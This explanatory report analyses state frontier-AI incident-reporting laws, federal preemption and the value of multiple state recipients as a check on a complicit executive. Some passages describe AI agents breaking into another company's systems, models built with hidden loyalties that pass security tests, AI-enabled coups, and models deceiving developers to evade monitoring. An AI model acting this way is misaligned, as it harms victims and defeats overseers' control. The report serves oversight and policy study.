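# State AI Reporting Laws and Federal Preemption: Can States Check a National Government That Sides with AI Developers?

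## What state AI reporting laws are and how federal law can displace them

State AI reporting laws require the companies building the most powerful AI models to tell a state government about serious safety failures and risks. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. They cover frontier developers, which are companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. Events that a developer must report are called critical safety incidents.

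In the United States, valid federal law overrides state law, and since 2025 the president has opposed most regulation of AI. State AI reporting laws therefore raise a question about checks on power as well as safety. If the national executive benefits from what a developer is doing and doesn't want it investigated, a report to a state office might still expose it, provided the report reveals the danger and the state law survives federal opposition.

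### Why governments want reports

AI developers know things about their models that outsiders have no way to find out. Their staff use a model before any customer does, and see it fail tests or do things nobody asked for. In a September 16, 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations complained that neither lawmakers nor the public had any real insight into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety promises (ARI, 2026). They also charged that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. These groups are arguing for regulation, but their point that developers hold the information is hard to dispute.

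A reporting duty requires a company to share some of that information with people outside it. Airlines have long had to notify federal investigators of accidents, and drug makers have had to pass on reports of serious side effects.

A report is useful only if people act on it. Officials can investigate or seek a fine, people harmed by the incident can sue, and legislators can write stricter laws. The company can also lose customers and staff because of bad publicity. These responses can come quickly. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes some of what followed: a class action in a California court under the state's computer-access statute, a *New York Times* story based on internal emails about unheeded security warnings,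 and a round of safety pledges at the White House. The groups behind the September letter cited that summer's incidents as grounds for binding federal standards.

The same consequences also give a company reason not to disclose. Duball reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock offering, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that expects a disclosure to lead to a lawsuit will not always make it voluntarily, which is the argument for requiring disclosure by law.

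### Why the national executive may be a poor sole recipient

The federal government is the obvious recipient of such reports because it has intelligence agencies and staff with security clearances and can act nationwide, but it is also a customer of AI developers. The opening section of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and praises the faster adoption of AI across government. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) gives the example of Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Foundry platform already supports work at the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Health and Human Services. The administration has also engaged Palantir to link data across agencies.

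An agency that depends on an AI system has a motive to interpret bad news about it charitably. The motive is stronger if the agency wants the dangerous capability itself, such as unusual skill at surveillance or at breaking into computers. In the extreme case, the executive branch is complicit, meaning it gains from what a developer conceals and will not act on a report of it.

Under the June 2026 order, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains, the National Security Agency runs classified tests of advanced models, and the government gets time to review them before release. The agency has the expertise to judge whether a model is dangerous in a cyberattack, but it also spies on foreign computer networks and could use such a model itself. Outsiders have had little chance to see how the review works. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for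 testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the public must be able to oversee the government's review. There may be good reasons for secrecy, since publishing a test helps people cheat it, and none of this is evidence that officials have hidden a danger. Still, a federal report would go to a body that has its own interests and works largely out of public view.

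*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, argues that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the likeliest to do so. Even a dictator now needs soldiers to obey orders and civil servants to carry out policy, and these people can refuse. Forethought argues that replacing them with AI systems that answer to one leader would remove that possibility. It also warns that the head of an AI company could have systems built with a hidden loyalty that pass security tests and act on it later, and that a few officials or executives could keep for themselves the strongest systems for weapons design, planning and hacking. In one scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts presidential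 directives first and makes only minimal legal checks, and continues even as officials resign in protest.

Forethought's April 2025 report concerns AI far more advanced than what existed at the time. Its ranking of potential coup leaders rests on reasoning about who has authority and access, since there are no past AI coups to count. The ranking matters for where reports should go, because a purely federal channel would run from the leaders of AI projects to the head of state, and both are on the list. Forethought's remedies include sharing more information about what models can do and how developers use their computing power, and having technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but notes that some are beyond any one person's reach. A state statute is partly such a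 safeguard, because no president can repeal it, although Congress can override it.

### What federal law requires in December 2026

No federal statute requires frontier developers to report AI safety incidents or catastrophic risks, the very large harms that the state laws address, though general securities or cybersecurity rules may cover a particular event. President Biden's October 2023 executive order came closest by imposing testing and reporting requirements on developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*).

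Voluntary arrangements have taken its place. The June 2026 order invites companies to show the government new models before release, but Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a license or prior clearance. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord with four safety commitments. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

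*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates added to the companies' pledges in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

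Federal review may have more force in practice than the documents suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a proposed licensing system for advanced models as effectively a formal version of what the administration already does. But an executive that grants approval informally can also waive the need for it, and no court will enforce a pledge to cooperate as it would a statutory duty to report.

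Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws. One, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. For now, state laws are the only US statutes that require these reports.

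### How preemption works

Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution, the federal laws made under it, and treaties the supreme law of the land. *The Law of Preemption* (2020), a manual from the National Association of Attorneys General, treats the clause as a rule for choosing between laws. State and federal governments both exercise power over the same people, and where their laws conflict, the federal law prevails. A judge therefore has to identify a valid federal law and then determine how much state law Congress meant it to displace.

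In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Preemption*, 2023). For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, so no state can cap air fares.

Even when a federal statute doesn't mention preemption, a court may infer that Congress intended only the federal government to regulate a subject. According to Duke University (2022), this field preemption can arise when federal rules are so complete that they leave states nothing to add, or when a federal interest dominates the subject. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for breaking federal rules on the registration of foreign nationals. Arizona was punishing only what federal law already prohibited, but states could not regulate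 in that field at all.

Conflict preemption is narrower and displaces a state law only where it conflicts with federal law. One kind of conflict arises when a company cannot obey both laws. Federal law requires the maker of a generic drug to copy the brand-name label, so in 2011 the Supreme Court threw out state-law claims that generic makers should have strengthened their warnings. The other kind arises when a company could obey both laws, but the state rule would obstruct a federal aim. In 2000 the Court blocked a state-law suit that faulted Honda for leaving out an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let car makers choose among several safety systems.

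These doctrines protect the AI reporting laws somewhat as long as Congress does not act. Hung argues that courts have never found federal silence a persuasive basis for field preemption in areas that states have traditionally governed, such as public safety. Courts have also often presumed that Congress does not displace these traditional state powers unless it makes that purpose clear. But in 2016 the Supreme Court declined to apply this presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause, and a Congress determined to stop state AI laws would write such a clause.

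Apart from how they displace state laws, such statutes differ in how much room they leave the states. Under floor preemption, federal law sets only a minimum. If Congress required developers to report an incident within 30 days, a state could still require them to report it within three. Hung describes the Clean Air Act as working this way, with the federal government setting national standards and states writing their own plans, which must meet the standards and may sometimes exceed them.

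Under ceiling preemption, 30 days would be the most any state could demand. Federal meat-inspection law sets such a ceiling by barring states from adding to the federal rules for slaughterhouses. In 2012 the Supreme Court relied on that ceiling to void California's rules on the treatment of pigs too weak to walk.

A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing laws on a subject for a set number of years. It can leave a gap, because Congress doesn't have to pass a rule of its own. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016. A moratorium on state AI laws that the House included in a 2025 budget bill would have lasted ten years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a three-year version from June 2026.

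A federal bill may also contain a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law the bill leaves in place. Duke University cautions that the clause's effect depends greatly on its exact wording, so readers can learn little from a promise to "protect state laws" until the text is available.

### What Washington cannot do by order

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It is not one of the three kinds of law that the Supremacy Clause makes supreme, so it cannot by itself cancel a state statute. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that President George W. Bush's memorandum directing state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners did not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure. A president can tell an agency to issue a preemptive regulation, but the agency needs statutory authority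 to do so. Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, therefore works through lawsuits and agency action.

Foreign affairs are an exception, because a president's policy there can sometimes displace state law even when Congress has passed no statute preempting it. The leading case concerns a disclosure law. California required insurers to publish information about policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the requirement, five to four, because it interfered with a policy that the president had pursued through agreements with foreign governments. An ordinary domestic order on AI has no such agreements behind it, but a president who calls AI reporting a matter of international security could cite the case.

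The Constitution also bars the federal government from commanding state officials, a limit known as the anti-commandeering rule. The rule derives from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers not given to the federal government. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local law enforcement carry out background checks on gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The Court reasoned that Congress could regulate sports betting directly but could not dictate what state legislatures may enact. To preempt state law, a federal law must apply to private parties, either by restricting what they do or by giving them rights.

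Hung suggests that the 2025 moratorium came close to breaking this rule, since it took away the states' power to legislate and gave them no other role. This argument is hard to win because all preemption takes away some power to legislate, and Hung grants that the moratorium commanded no state to act. A careful drafter could also phrase a moratorium as a right of AI companies to be free of state rules, as the *Murphy* Court read the airline statute.

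Congress can void California's AI reporting law, but neither Congress nor the president can make California's officials run a federal program in its place. Congress can offer a state money with conditions, and the state can refuse it. It is less certain whether Congress may require states only to hand over information. The Supreme Court expressly left that question open in *Printz*, and the answer would matter to a state office that holds confidential incident reports.

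### Timeline, September 2024 to December 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for large AI models, on September 29, 2024. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill, and on September 29 Newsom signed SB 53, California's reporting law. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11 (Federal Register, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act the same month. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. By early June, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department had intervened in a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Trump signed the order on AI and security on June 2, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their three-year preemption draft the same week. In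 July OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and Illinois enacted SB 315, its reporting law. On July 23 Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The administration finalized its testing framework at the start of August. On September 14, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. Three days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, and by October 4 Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a federal task force that the director of national intelligence chairs. In early December the task force set its first deadlines for the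 companies, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members released the draft SAFE AI Act.

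## The argument that several state governments make a safer check than one national one

The case for sending AI incident reports to states as well as to Washington has four premises:

1. A complicit executive ignores the reports it receives.
2. Other governments receive the same information.
3. At least one of those governments has different interests from the executive's.
4. That government can act on what it learns.

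If all four premises are true, a single willing state can pursue a danger that federal officials would rather leave alone. But the argument fails if any premise is false, and the second and fourth are the most doubtful.

### Madison and Landau

James Madison made the constitutional version of this argument in Federalist 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed Constitution. He wrote that Americans would divide power first between the national and state governments and then among the branches of each. The people's rights would have a "double security", because the two levels of government would control each other while each also controlled itself. Federalist 46 describes how states might resist an unpopular federal measure. Their officials could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, and their legislatures could obstruct the measure. If the national government threatened all the states,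 they would write to one another and plan a common response. Madison expected people to side with their state governments because they would feel closer to them.

The law now protects states less than this history might suggest. According to Young (2025), in *States in the Separation of Powers*, federalism doctrine since the New Deal has largely become a matter of checks and balances, and states have few formal protections comparable to the old doctrine that confined Congress to a list of powers. A state's ability to check the national executive therefore depends a good deal on politics.

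The administrative version of this argument comes from the political scientist Martin Landau. His article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) opens with a flight that landed safely despite a faulty rudder. The pilot could compensate because an airliner has more than one way of doing most things, so a task can still get done if one way fails. Engineers call this redundancy. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau argued that an organization can be more reliable than any of its parts, and that small additions of redundancy can bring large gains. Administrative reformers, by contrast, tended to see overlap between agencies as waste.

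According to Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau also thought that an organization with the bare minimum of parts could not detect its own errors. If only a federal agency holds an incident report, outsiders can't tell whether the agency has stayed silent because the incident was trivial, but a state with its own copy can. In Acquisition Talk's example, the Defense Department was paying more than $400 million for a rocket launch and had no good way of knowing that this was too much until SpaceX built a rocket that could do it for under $100 million.

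*When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) traces the engineering idea of redundancy to John von Neumann, who in 1956 proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave. States don't need a majority to act on an incident report, since any state that takes the report seriously can open an investigation. This also leads to more false alarms, because one state can pursue a report that the others were right to dismiss.

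### What a complicit executive would do with a report

The first premise is true almost by definition, but the executive branch employs millions of people who don't all share the president's interests. An analyst who reads an alarming report might take it to an inspector general or a congressional committee.

A complicit executive might not only ignore a report but also obstruct other governments' investigations. *Agonistic Federalism*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes such obstruction after federal immigration agents killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during a deployment in Minnesota. An FBI official who tried to investigate Good's death had to leave, and federal agencies blocked state and local investigations of both killings. State AI reporting laws offer some protection because the developer sends its report directly to the state. Officials don't have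 to ask a federal agency for that first piece of evidence, although they may need federal records later.

States can be useful even if the federal executive isn't complicit, because an agency that has lost its staff or its interest in AI safety will also leave reports unread. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI laws are brittle if they depend on the executive's cooperation, and points to the quick revocation of the Biden order on AI.

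### Channels that fail together

States can only read what a developer sends them. If the developer hides an incident, or its staff never notice it, no government receives a report. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several channels at once.

Downer describes how such failures have surprised engineers. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean when volcanic ash clogged them. The plane could fly on one engine, and the aviation industry thought losing all four so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted only after the plane lost altitude and left the ash cloud. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down after producing a number too large for it to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which shut down for the same reason milliseconds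 later, and the rocket broke up.

The usual reliability calculation misses these cases because it multiplies the failure probabilities of the parts. That is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

Suppose three government offices could each act on a report, and each has a 0.3 probability of failing to do so. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often such offices fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about one in 37.

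Now suppose that half of each office's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a developer that conceals the incident. With a probability of 0.15, that cause disables all three offices together. Each office also has a 0.15 probability of failing for its own reasons, and the probability that all three do so is 0.15 cubed, or about 0.003. The total is about 0.153, nearly six times the earlier figure. (Adding the two numbers slightly overstates the risk, because it counts twice the cases in which both happen, but the exact answer also rounds to 0.153.)

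| Number of offices | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.150 |

When the offices share a cause of failure, the second office brings most of the benefit. The third adds a little, and the next seven add almost nothing, because no number of offices can push the risk below 0.15. Reducing the shared cause helps much more. If it accounted for a quarter of each office's risk instead of half, the probability that all three failed would fall to about 0.086. These numbers don't measure how reliable state reporting is, but they show that a state adds more safety by building a different channel than by duplicating California's.

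Engineers try to create such differences, for example by having separate teams design two parts that do the same job, or by requiring each team to write its software in a different programming language. Downer reports that experiments have found this safer than using identical parts, but less safe than truly independent parts would be. Designers with similar training tend to produce similar designs when given the same specification. Legislators who borrow from one another's bills also produce similar laws, and the three state AI reporting laws share much of their wording.

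A more thorough approach is to use different inputs. US Navy navigators, for example, compare a satellite position with the ship's bearing from known landmarks, and they can be confident when the two agree. For AI incidents, a different input would be any source other than the developer's own report, such as an employee, an outside auditor or the victim of a break-in. Asterisk supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect workers who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability or a specific danger to the public. Workers who suffered retaliation could go to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided their case within 180 days, so an unfriendly department couldn't delay a case indefinitely.

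### Why a state would want to act

Jessica Bulman-Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *Partisan Federalism* (2014) that states oppose the federal government mostly when the other party controls it. She doubts that being a state gives a government a motive to resist Washington. Madison had assumed it did, because people were loyal to their states. In 2010, for example, Republican officials in 27 states sued to overturn President Obama's health care law, and no Democratic state official joined them. A few years earlier, Democratic officials in eight states had funded embryonic stem cell research after a Republican president restricted federal money for it.

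Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes had already made a similar argument about the branches of the federal government in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, they disputed the view taught in schools that dividing the government into branches is enough to make each branch check the others. They saw the parties as the real rivals, so a Congress and a president of the same party have little reason to restrain each other. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* gives supporting examples. The Watergate investigation, the 1975 Church Committee on domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings all took place while a Republican was president and Democrats controlled at least part of Congress.

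This partly supports the third premise. When one party controls both Congress and the White House, the other usually still governs some states, and Bulman-Pozen expects that to continue. For now, though, the check works best against Republican presidents, because the states with AI reporting laws, California, New York and Illinois, all have Democratic governors. Their officials have an obvious motive to pursue a report that embarrasses a Republican administration, and would have much less of one if a Democrat became president in January 2029. A Republican-led state might have its own reporting law by then, but the White House has pressed such states not to regulate AI.

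Gregory Elinson, a legal scholar, studied the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump and attempts to reform immigration, health care and social security. He argues that disagreement within a party restrains presidents, as well as opposition from the other party. A Democratic state attorney general might well investigate a company that a Democratic president wanted to protect, particularly if the party were divided over AI.

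But a state official who opposes the president may still not be independent of the developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, which collects taxes from their employees and investors. A California official could hesitate to damage one of the state's most valuable companies. Illinois and New York have less at stake, which is a better reason to give them copies of the reports than simply having more offices hold them.

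### Five stages from incident to response

Even a state that wants to act can do so only if the check's first four stages succeed: an event triggers the duty to report, the report arrives, capable staff read it, and someone may lawfully use or release it. The risk of failure accumulates quickly in such a chain. Acquisition Talk gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, which succeeds only about 37% of the time. This check has only five stages, including the state's action, but each is less than 99% reliable.

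Extra recipients help least at the first stage. If an event falls outside the legal definition of a critical safety incident, the developer does not have to report it to anyone. If that definition covers only half of the events that matter, the states that use it can catch at most half, whether there are three of them or 50. Another state helps here only if its definition covers events that the others leave out.

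At the second stage, sending a report to several states protects against its being lost or misdirected. This is less useful against a dishonest developer, which can send the same misleading document to every state. Lying still becomes riskier, because enforcers in more than one state could bring a case if the lie were discovered. Officials could also compare what the developer told each of them.

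The third stage requires people who can recognize a serious problem in a technical document. Asterisk notes that most state attorneys general lack the staff to evaluate AI products. Having three offices read a document is no better than having one if none of them has an expert. Asterisk proposes that Congress fund a network of technical advisers for state enforcers, based at the Federal Trade Commission. This would help in ordinary times, but the states would depend for expertise on the government they may need to check. A hostile administration could try to leave the network understaffed, even if the statute protected it. States could avoid this dependence by sharing their own experts or hiring them from universities, though they would have to pay for them.

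The fourth stage is whether the law lets officials share what they have learned. There are good reasons to keep reports confidential, since they may contain trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. But an official who understands a danger and can't tell the legislature, another state or the public has few options left. Sending reports to several states can help considerably, because if New York's rules let officials share something that California's don't, the information may still get out. A federal secrecy rule, however, could bind all the states at once. A complicit federal executive might claim, for example, that the material was classified.

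Having several states matters most at the last stage, because only one of them has to act. A state can usually sue a developer or seek a fine, but its powers against federal officials are narrower. Stark points out in *Firebreak Federalism* that states can prosecute federal officers for conduct outside their lawful authority, although courts decide case by case whether an officer is immune. Illinois, Connecticut and Vermont have also recently passed laws that let people sue federal officers for violating their constitutional rights. These powers are better suited to a shooting or an unlawful arrest than to a decision not to act against an AI developer, which may not break any law.

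States also have influence where they help run federal programs. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, in *Uncooperative Federalism*, describe how a state can dissent from inside such a program, as an ally that Washington needs. Bulman-Pozen (2012), in *Federalism as a safeguard of the separation of powers*, adds that states can use authority from Congress to check the federal executive, and can present themselves as carrying out Congress's wishes. But Congress has given states no such role in frontier AI safety. A federal law that let states enforce its reporting rules would give them one, and would put them in a stronger position than their own laws alone do.

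A state that acts must also expect federal retaliation. *Agonistic Federalism* recounts that after Maine allowed two transgender children to compete in a sporting event, the Department of Agriculture cut off money for programs that feed low-income children there. The administration demanded an apology from the governor before it would restore the funds. Every state relies on federal money, so the threat of losing it is another shared cause of failure that could deter many states at once. But states sometimes hold out. Stark reports that the Justice Department demanded complete voter lists from at least 40 states and sued more than half of them, and that states were resisting and winning in court.

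### Costs and diluted responsibility

Duplicate reporting costs money because developers have to track several sets of rules and each state has to pay staff to read the reports. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the cost of another form is small unless the duties conflict. State budgets are a more serious constraint, since an office that rarely receives a report is an easy target for cuts. Political scientists have asked whether this kind of duplication is wasteful or is what *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) calls a hedge against political uncertainty. The case for a hedge is good for AI reports, because a new president can, within days, change what federal agencies do with them.

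Redundancy can also make each part of a system work less well. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could increase the danger. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarizes Sagan's three reasons. The first is common-cause failure. The second is shirking, in which people check less carefully if they know that others are checking too. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they believe a backup will save them.

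State offices could easily shirk in this way. Officials in Albany and Springfield might assume that officials in Sacramento, with more AI companies nearby, had already studied a report. A developer might overcompensate by treating a report to three governments as a substitute for fixing the problem. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* provides some experimental support for the worry about shirking. People who shared the job of monitoring an automated system did no better as a team than one person working alone, though teams did gain an advantage when members expected feedback on their individual performance. States could apply this by requiring each office to publish how many reports it received and what it did about them, without revealing confidential details.

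Sagan's argument doesn't establish that a second guard is usually a mistake, because the result depends heavily on the assumed numbers, as Bunn (2004) showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 with every addition, and the force no longer became useless. With a multiplier of 0.95, it quickly became almost 100% effective. Nobody knew which assumption was right, so Bunn recommended collecting data from mock attacks. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan (2008), *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but it also depends on its assumptions. States could follow Bunn's advice by sending their offices test reports and checking whether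 anyone noticed the serious ones.

Bunn also observed that people can be braver in larger groups. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and they might stay and fight if there were more of them. States that fear retaliation from the federal government may likewise be more willing to sue together than alone. Madison had a similar idea in Federalist 46.

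Each additional recipient of a dangerous report is also another place from which it can leak. Downer uses a thought experiment about aircraft engines to show how adding backups can increase risk. Suppose that each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, that one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane, and that the plane can fly on a single engine. Having four engines instead of two makes a total loss of power much less likely but doubles the number of engines that can explode. The overall risk of losing the plane is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. A confidential report on how a model breaks into computers could be similarly destructive if hackers stole it from a poorly protected state office. This is a reason to limit the technical detail in reports and to send them to a few well-secured recipients rather than all 50 states.

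### Captured states and national effects

Adding states as recipients of reports can make a safer check even if some of those states are untrustworthy. States are not naturally more honest than the federal government. *Agonistic Federalism* cites work by Jacob Grumbach on states as incubators of anti-democratic tactics, and by Miriam Seifter on gerrymandered legislatures that distort what voters want. A company may also find a state legislature easier to influence than Congress. But if a developer captures one state office and that office withholds its copy of a report, the others still have theirs. The developer would have to capture every office that receives the report, or persuade Congress to override all of the states' laws with one statute. Persuading Congress is probably easier.

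Critics also object that a large state can end up regulating the whole country. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a California rule may change what it does in Texas, whose residents can't vote in California. Democracy Journal's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* replies that such spillovers have real drawbacks but also democratic benefits, because they make people in politically separate states deal with one another's policies and look for common ground. Bulman-Pozen adds that people may feel represented by a distant state that their own party governs. Neither reply will satisfy a Texan who dislikes California's policy, though Texans do elect representatives to Congress, which can displace the state law.

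The complaint is weaker against reporting than against most regulation. A report to California takes nothing away from Texans, who may benefit from what it reveals. But if a state acts on a report by forcing a developer to change or withdraw a model, it may be making that decision for users in every state. Asterisk, which favors spreading authority beyond the federal executive, concedes that this can also slow a future administration with good policies, and that some state experiments will be unwise.

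## The California, New York and Illinois reporting laws compared

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act in early 2026 to follow California's model. The three laws share most of their text but differ in how fast a developer must report, which office gets the report and what that office may do with it. What a second or third state adds depends on these differences.

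### Who must comply and what they publish

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model intending to use more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can also exceed the threshold by further training an existing model. The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers counts affiliates' revenue, so a big company can't avoid it by housing its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

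New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use the same thresholds. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities. Companies that only build products on someone else's model have no duties under it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

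Each large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company treats a model's abilities as dangerous, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. The company writes the framework itself, and breaking it violates state law. This gives companies a reason to make only vague commitments, which are hard to break. New York's requirement is slightly stricter, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one.

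Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. All frontier developers must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

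A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps for its own use, because that duty begins when a third party gets access. For such models, the laws instead require a large frontier developer to send the state a confidential internal-use summary every three months, covering any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. California lets the developer choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, while New York's office has to agree to one. The words "any assessment" leave a gap, since a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. But its framework must explain how it assesses internal risks, and skipping an assessment promised there would breach the framework.

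### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The laws define a critical safety incident in the same four categories, with the same wording.

One category of reportable incident covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. If a foreign intelligence service copied an advanced model's weights and used them secretly, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under this category until someone was killed or injured as a result.

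Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Falls in a company's share price don't count as damage. On the most natural reading, a model that broke into a hospital network on its own and caused $200 million in damage, but injured nobody, would not meet this definition.

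The laws also cover "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". None defines loss of control, and no amount of property damage qualifies under this category.

Only the remaining category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The category therefore excludes a model that lies to a customer or one that openly ignores its instructions. The developer initially decides whether the increase in risk was material, and a company that wants to avoid a report can usually find a reason to think it wasn't.

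Most of the definition therefore covers disasters that have already happened, and only the deception category is designed to catch a warning sign. The California Legislature could have written a broader definition, as it did in SB 53's whistleblower protections, which also count theft of model weights that damages property. All three states have the same gap, which became a practical problem with the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026.

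California has no quick way to fix this. Starting in 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but "critical safety incident" isn't on that list, and the legislature has to adopt any change the department recommends. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update definitions directly, according to *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy.

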